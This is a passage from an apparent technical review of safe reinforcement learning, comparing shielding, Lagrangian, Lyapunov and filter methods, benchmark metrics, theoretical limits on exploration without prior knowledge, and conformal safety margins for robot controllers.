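Krasowski and colleagues tested action projection, action replacement and action masking, which are designed to prevent all violations. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be picked at random from the safe actions or generated by a backup controller. Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions.

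They compared the three methods on a pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Before training, they computed an invariant set that allows for every disturbance within fixed bounds, and all three methods used it. They trained five algorithms with ten runs each. No protected agent left the safe set during training, but the unprotected agents did, even after their learning had converged.

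The table shows the average return of the trained quadrotor policies (closer to zero is better), followed by the share of steps in which the method changed the action. Masking has no second number because it never changes an action after the agent has chosen it.

| Protection | TD3 | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, random safe action | −0.19 / 12% | −0.39 / 23% | −0.13 / 2% |
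| Replacement, backup controller | −0.26 / 5% | −0.27 / 27% | −0.34 / 41% |
| Projection | −0.25 / 26% | −0.31 / 47% | −0.34 / 46% |
| Masking | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| None | −0.90 | −0.86 | −0.11 |

During training, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the best average return across all five algorithms, though no method was best with every one. Projection intervened more often than replacement. It puts the action on the edge of the safe set, and Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors could also leave the projection without a solution, so it needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter.

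With discrete PPO, adding a penalty for interventions cut projection's interventions from 46% of steps to 2% and improved the return from −0.34 to −0.24.

Unprotected discrete PPO had a return of −0.11 and no violations in the final test. Judged by that test alone, protection only made this agent worse. The argument for protection is that it prevented violations during training.

### Problems with the measures

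*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmarks compare only the return and cost of the final policy. Some papers track violations throughout training but count them in separate evaluation episodes. *CAPSULE* reports results from ten such episodes after each update and trains its dynamics model on offline data beforehand, so the count excludes violations during exploration or data collection. The excess that Tomilin and colleagues report also comes from evaluations. Ray and colleagues recommend counting all violations that occur during training itself.

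"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures safety over the whole of training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. The paper concedes that this doesn't distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one. An agent that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 per episode has the same cost rate as one that always has a cost of 25. The measure of Tomilin and colleagues separates the two, giving 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. But it also gives 0 to an agent with no unsafe steps, because it ignores every cost below the limit. The cost rate also makes longer runs look safer. If an agent has 100,000 unsafe steps early on and none afterwards, its cost rate is 0.01 after 10 million steps and 0.0002 after 500 million.

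Averages over episodes can similarly hide severe violations. Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every episode, while another has a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and 0 in the rest. Both average 1, though the first may only brush against obstacles and the second may crash. *SB-TRPO* reports a safety probability next to the average cost. If this is the share of episodes without any violation, the first policy scores 0% and the second 99%, which makes the second look safer even if its violations are much more severe. Perkins and Barto published their worst trials alongside the means, but the benchmarks' summary tables give no worst cases.

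A count of zero violations also means little without knowing what the designer supplied. Krasowski and colleagues gave their agents a model of the system, bounds on its disturbances and an invariant set, while a Lagrangian agent in Safety Gym learned about hazards only from its sensors and the costs it incurred. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the filter had no training violations, but it could simulate each action in advance, which CPO, the method it was compared with, could not do.

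Most benchmarks avoid this problem by leaving out methods that need a model. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) instead makes the equations of motion available to any method and adds repeatable disturbances, so that researchers can test conventional controllers and learning agents on the same task. Zhao and colleagues point out that its systems are simple ones, such as a cart with a pole and a quadrotor restricted to one or two dimensions.

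### The families compared

The next table excludes tests of a method by its inventors. An empty cell means that no comparison described here tested that point.

| Family | Information given beforehand | Guarantee | Violations during training | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods | constraint cost and limit | expected total, after convergence | about a quarter of PPO's cost rate in the tests of Ray and colleagues; temporary excesses in those of Tomilin and colleagues | 24 to 33% of PPO's return in Safety Gym |
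| CPO and PCPO | constraint cost and limit | loose bound on the expected total after each update | CPO: 65% of PPO's cost rate in Safety Gym | CPO: 78% of PPO's return in Safety Gym; PCPO: 40% in the tests of Ji and colleagues |
| Learned safety layer | transitions recorded without the layer | every step, if the forecast is right | low costs with simple robots, high with the ant, according to Zhao and colleagues | poor in most tasks |
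| Filters with a computed invariant set | model and disturbance bounds | every step | none, according to Krasowski and colleagues | better or worse, depending on the algorithm |
| Predictive filters | model, terminal set and backup controller | every step, at a chosen probability | | |
| Perkins and Barto's action sets | equations of motion and a Lyapunov function | reaching the target | | |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues' certified regions | rough model, error bounds, Lyapunov function and baseline policy | stability with high probability | | |
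| Lyapunov method for CMDPs (2018) | baseline policy within the limit | expected total after each update, if values are exact | above the limit early on, from a random start | |
| Lyapunov projections for continuous actions | baseline policy within the limit | none with learned values | | |

The only result on training violations for a Lyapunov method comes from Satija and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method. Gill and Constantiescu also compared the Lyapunov actor-critic with their own algorithm, but they measured rewards and violations of the descent condition, not violations of a safety limit.

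None of the five benchmark comparisons includes a Lyapunov method. Krasowski and colleagues considered only methods with hard guarantees. They class the work of Berkenkamp and colleagues as probabilistic and the 2018 method of Chow and colleagues as a soft-constraint method, and they describe soft-constraint methods as potentially unsafe early in training. That description fits the neural-network versions of Chow's method, but the exact algorithm stays within the constraint limit from the start if its baseline policy does.

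The method needs a baseline, which Mhamed and Gu see as a limit on its generality. This requirement may also explain why the other benchmarks leave the method out. A fair test would start all the methods from the same safe baseline.

The closest substitute is the evidence on CPO, which Ray and colleagues note is closely connected to θ-projection. CPO had trouble staying within the constraint limit in Safety Gym, which is a reason to doubt that θ-projection would do so there. This evidence is less informative about a-projection, which corrects individual actions.

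## Assumptions and limits the methods share

None of the methods compared above can guarantee safety from the first action without prior information, such as a Lyapunov function, a model or a safe baseline policy. A short argument shows why even a better algorithm would need some such information.

### An agent that knows nothing

Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons, one of which wrecks it. The robot has no data, so it presses the left button with the same probability p whichever button is dangerous. It is wrecked with probability p if the left button is dangerous and 1 − p if the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a better than even chance of survival in both cases. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a version of this the "Heaven or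 Hell" problem. A third button that does nothing would keep the robot safe, but only if the robot had prior knowledge of what that button does.

An agent that survives its first choice can still be destroyed by a later one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers environments where destruction is repeatedly possible. In these environments, an agent that explores enough to become optimal in the long run ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

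Plaut and colleagues point out that most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that either something resets the agent regularly or every mistake is reversible. Other results compare the agent with the best policy only in the states the agent has reached, so an agent trapped where every action is equally bad counts as successful.

### What a safe baseline makes possible

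An agent with a safe baseline can learn without ever exceeding a limit on expected cost. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a finite CMDP with K episodes of fixed length, where the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. Earlier algorithms kept the reward lost during learning to the order of √K, but their bounds let the constraint violation grow at the same rate.

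Their first algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts from a baseline whose expected constraint cost D_B is strictly below the limit d₀. It raises every estimated constraint cost by

(1 + HS) √(Z/N)

where N counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state at that step, and Z is a logarithmic term. At first even the baseline's raised cost is too high, so the agent simply runs the baseline. Once that cost falls below the midpoint between D_B and d₀, the agent chooses the most promising policy among those whose raised cost is within the limit. With high probability, every policy it runs respects d₀, and the total reward it gives up is of order

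H³ √(S³AK) / (d₀ − D_B)

A baseline close to the limit leaves little room to experiment, so learning is slow.

The formula is too conservative to use as it stands. With ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and 1 unit of unused limit, the baseline's raised cost takes more than 100 million episodes to reach the midpoint, even if the baseline always follows the same path, which makes N grow as fast as possible.

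The second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, doesn't need to be given a safe policy, but it must know that one exists and know its cost. It is a Lagrangian method whose limit starts stricter than d₀ and gradually relaxes towards it. The agent can break the real limit in early episodes, but the total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. In this total, episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it. The constant can also be very large, because it grows with the number of episodes needed before the stricter limit is sure to be achievable. For the same small problem at 95% confidence, that number is about 170 billion.

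### The price of exact compliance

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how much harder learning becomes when the final policy may not exceed the limit at all. Their algorithm can request samples of any action in any state from a simulator. If the final policy may miss both the optimum and the limit by ε, it needs about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

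samples, ignoring logarithms, which is no more than without a constraint. If the policy must respect the limit exactly (strict feasibility), the number is

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²)

where ζ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy. They prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factor.

The factor arises because an algorithm with imperfect estimates has to aim below the limit by some margin Δ. To lower the best policy's cost by Δ, it can run the safest policy instead in a fraction Δ/ζ of runs. Each of those runs gives up at most 1/(1 − γ) in reward, so the average loss is at most ε if Δ = (1 − γ)ζε. Replacing ε with Δ in the first formula gives the second.

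With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the largest possible total discounted cost is 100. Exact compliance then takes about 100 times as many samples as approximate compliance if the safest policy's total cost is 10 below the limit, and about 10,000 times as many if it is 1 below.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) extends both results to an agent that has to learn by acting. The agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if small violations are acceptable and SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) for exact compliance. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which covers long-run averages, the strict bound also grows like 1/ζ². Strict feasibility in these results applies only to the policy that learning returns, so the agent may exceed the limit while it collects data.

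### A baseline built on the wrong model

Even a fairly rough baseline can help. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Vibration Control*, Thorat, Singh and Nayek (2025) modelled a structure as a mass on a spring with a damper and simulated its response to an earthquake. An agent that learned from scratch with the Lyapunov actor-critic caused far larger accelerations during training than the earthquake did alone. Thorat and colleagues therefore added half the output of a linear-quadratic regulator to the agent's force.

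The regulator's design used arbitrary values for the mass (1.6), damping (−0.5) and stiffness (181). The true values were 1, 0.4 and 100, and the spring was slightly nonlinear. The regulator still reduced the vibrations. Adding its force to the agent's greatly reduced the accelerations during training, and the final policy outperformed the regulator alone while using less force.

They call the method model-free, but the regulator contains useful knowledge because, as they note, the assumed and true systems both behave like a mass on a spring. The errors in the assumed values also happen to help. The assumed system has damping of −0.5, so it gains energy by itself, and a regulator that stabilises it must add more than 0.5 of damping. This more than doubles the true structure's damping. The test was a simulation with one moving mass and no constraint on acceleration, so it shows a reduction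 in risk but provides no guarantee.

Wendl and colleagues guarantee safety throughout learning, but their theorem requires more of the baseline, which must be at least as safe as the optimal policy from every state, including states the baseline would never enter on its own. In one of their simulated tests, the baseline came from two million recorded transitions. A real robot would have to collect such data safely. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which uses statistical bounds to control the risk of each new policy, also assumes a safe initial policy.

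### Asking for help

Some researchers think an agent can manage with much less. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that an agent can identify all unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps if it is allowed to experience some unsafe events. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) presents a method that needs no stabilising initial policy, only a very short history of measurements. The paper describes this history as the fundamental minimum for zero violation.

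Plaut and colleagues use a mentor instead of prior knowledge. In an unfamiliar state, the agent asks what the mentor would do and copies the answer. It treats a state as unfamiliar if it is far from the states it has already asked about. This assumes that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in a similar one.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the probability of catastrophe approaches the mentor's own while the rate of questions falls to zero. The 2025 paper extends this to earning reward in an environment without resets.

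The 2025 guarantee weakens quickly as the number of state features, n, increases. Over T steps, the bound on lost reward grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, reducing the average loss per step to a tenth takes 10⁴ steps with one feature and 10²² with ten. The mentor also has to know what is safe, so the approach still needs prior knowledge, but from a person who is available throughout learning.

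### Cost estimates that come out too low

Even with a safe baseline, most proofs assume exact values or a correct model, while the algorithms use estimates. An algorithm that minimizes estimated cost tends to pick actions whose cost it has underestimated, so the errors don't cancel out. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates is about 3.5 on average.

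In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in CPO and in a Lagrangian method with a PID controller. During training, the learned cost estimates were consistently lower than averages over 1,000 episodes. This is probably one reason CPO exceeded its limit so often in Safety Gym. As *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes, a reward estimate only has to rank the actions correctly, whereas an underestimated cost can make an unsafe policy look safe.

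Gao and colleagues' remedy is to store the unsafe states the agent has visited and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. This significantly reduced violations at a similar return, but the agent has to enter unsafe states before the method can store them. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost networks and uses an upper confidence bound on their estimates, which is safer but rules out some acceptable policies.

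### Margins that fit the wrong policy

A safety filter can allow for model error by tightening its constraint. If the barrier function changes by at most L per unit of prediction error, and the error is at most e, a margin of Le is enough. *Learning to Nudge* (2026), which trains a robot to move safely among closely packed objects, uses this argument to carry safety over from the learned model to the real system. The margin shrinks as the model improves, but it is sufficient only if e is a true bound on the error.

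Conformal prediction estimates the bound from data. Given 99 errors on held-out data, the next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest with a probability of at least 95%, as long as the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition because the policy changes between collecting the data and producing the new errors.

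Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well a safety filter's error margin held for policies other than the one that had collected the data. Their filter predicts features of the next state with a linear model and uses a barrier condition with a conformal margin. The margin covered about 95% of errors for the policy that had collected the data. For trained policies on a three-dimensional quadrotor tracking task, median coverage was 31%, and for some quadrotor policies it was as low as 3%.

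The cause was how they had collected the data. The collecting policy added very little noise to its actions, so it did almost the same thing whenever it was in the same state, and the regression could not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state. For one of the quadrotor's four motors, the model even got the sign of its effect on vertical speed wrong. Widening the margin didn't solve this, because margins recalibrated for a distant policy grew by a factor of 5 to 13, which left the motors too little power to satisfy the altitude constraints. Collecting data with much larger noise raised median coverage to between 88 and 96% on the quadrotor tasks, but it also made data collection more dangerous because rare diverging episodes became more likely.

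A filter can exploit the structure of some errors. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) argues that ignoring how the error depends on the action makes behaviour overcautious or guarantees invalid. Its method learns a model that is linear in the action and adjusts the margin as new errors appear.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) also presents a method that adapts while the system runs. Its filter hands control to a learned safe policy when the predicted safety of an action is too low, and it becomes stricter after each prediction that overestimates safety. In simulation, it caused fewer violations than a fixed threshold. The method guarantees that the long-run share of these errors approaches a chosen level. At 5% and ten steps per second, that allows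 an error every two seconds on average. An error isn't necessarily an accident, but the guarantee concerns learned safety values, and the safe policy that takes over is not certified.

### Testing the finished controller

A conformal margin that holds for a single prediction with 95% confidence doesn't hold for a whole episode with the same confidence. For 95% confidence over 500 steps with two constraints, each prediction needs 99.995% confidence, and a finite conformal margin at that level requires about 20,000 held-out errors. Kushwaha and Biron had too few, so their margin would have been infinite.

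They instead test the finished controller directly. They fix a list of margins in advance and run up to 300 new episodes with each, stopping at the first margin that fails. A margin passes if no more than 8 of 300 episodes are unsafe, which certifies with 95% confidence that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe. This test needs no assumption about the model. Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 passed, and none had more than 4% unsafe episodes in a further test. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) likewise certifies a complete controller, one that switches between a task policy and a learned safe policy.

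Such certificates restore a guarantee for deployment but not for learning. Any policy update invalidates them, and the test itself may include unsafe episodes.

The loss in performance depends on how close to the limit the system operates. On the quadrotors, at most 3% of steps were near a constraint, and the policies passed with no margin and no loss of return. Two simulated running robots had to obey a speed limit and spent 69% and 99% of their steps near it. With the margins they needed to pass, they lost most of their return.

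### When the safe set stops growing

Treating unknown actions as unsafe until data prove otherwise can exclude the best safe policy. To reach that policy, the agent has to collect data that prove more actions safe, using only actions that are already permitted.

How far a learner can safely expand its set of permitted actions depends on how much it can infer about one action from the results of another. Take a heater that must not exceed 80 °C. The operator knows that setting 3 gives 60 °C and that each further unit adds at most 10 °C, so settings up to 5 are safe. If setting 5 gives only 70 °C, setting 6 is safe too, and the permitted range grows. Without the bound, the operator could infer nothing about setting 3.1 from measurements at setting 3. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that when the safe set can't grow, any learner that is always safe loses at least a fixed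 amount of reward in every round.

The safe set can also stop growing before it includes the best action. If settings 7 and 8 overheat the system but setting 9 switches on a cooling fan, the agent never discovers setting 9. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) therefore guarantees only that exploration either enlarges the safe set or has covered everything safely reachable from the starting set.

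Wendl and colleagues are more optimistic. Their algorithm, SOOPER, adds a bonus to the reward wherever its model is uncertain, so the agent explores even where it expects little reward. When it plans in simulation, an episode ends if the baseline would have to take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the takeover whenever it can safely earn more. They prove that the average reward lost per episode tends to zero, assuming smooth dynamics and an optimal policy that doesn't lie exactly at the safety limit. After learning on the real race car, the policy earned about twice the baseline's reward.

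A limit on expected cost lets the agent try an unknown policy in a small share of its episodes, which a constraint that must hold at every step doesn't allow. If an episode costs at most 10, the baseline costs 1 and the limit is 2, the agent can run any policy in one episode out of nine and the baseline in the rest. Liu and colleagues' 2021 proof uses a similar mixture of the baseline and the optimal policy.

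### Hidden states, heavier loads and more variables

Lyapunov and barrier functions depend on the state, but a robot may have only a camera. Huriot and colleagues compress images into a short description and learn safety values for it. They acknowledge that several true states may share one description, and that the learned value may not reflect the most dangerous of them. SOOPER stayed within its limit on a simulated cart and pole, which it observed through three successive 64-by-64-pixel images so that motion was visible. Its proof, however, assumes that the agent observes the full state.

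A filter can fail when the system changes, even if its model is accurate. When Kushwaha and Biron made their three-dimensional quadrotor 5% heavier, it broke the altitude limit in every test episode. It failed just as often after they replaced the learned model with the simulator's equations for the normal weight, which were 10 to 1,000 times more accurate. The quadrotor's thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of the available correction. Policies trained with a penalty and no filter failed less often, in 65% and 73% of episodes on the two tasks.

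Learning from new data doesn't automatically handle changes in the system's dynamics. SOOPER's theory keeps only the models that are consistent with all past episodes, so if a car's tyres wear down, data from before the wear may rule out the model that is now correct. Methods that adapt their margins can adjust to such changes, but only after errors have occurred.

The number of state variables limits learning as well as grid checks, because the sample bounds for CMDPs are proportional to the number of states, which grows with the number of variables. Wendl and colleagues avoid listing states by using neural networks. Their guarantee depends on the networks' uncertainty estimates, which they found reliable in practice.

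### Constraints that nobody wrote down

A filter enforces only the constraints it contains. In Kushwaha and Biron's three-dimensional tracking task, the filter included a minimum altitude, and the quadrotor never went below it under normal conditions. But the quadrotor broke limits on speed, angle or rotation in 12.6% of steps, about as often as an agent without protection (12.2%). Agents trained with a cost that covered every limit broke none of them. Kushwaha and Biron therefore use a Lagrange multiplier for the constraints that the filter leaves out.

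Some safety limits are hard to express as a formula, and several methods learn them from examples. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a barrier function to be positive on states that a safety sensor marked safe and negative on those it marked unsafe. The resulting bounds on the probability of leaving the safe set apply to the real system only if the learned set lies inside the true safe set. Huriot and colleagues train a classifier to recognise failures from compressed images. Both methods need examples of unsafe states and may miss kinds of failure that the examples don't include.

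The mentor approach doesn't require anyone to describe the constraint. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was, only what the mentor would have done. This suits cases where an expert can recognise danger more easily than define it, such as a surgeon supervising a robot. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so the agent may copy the mentor's mistakes.
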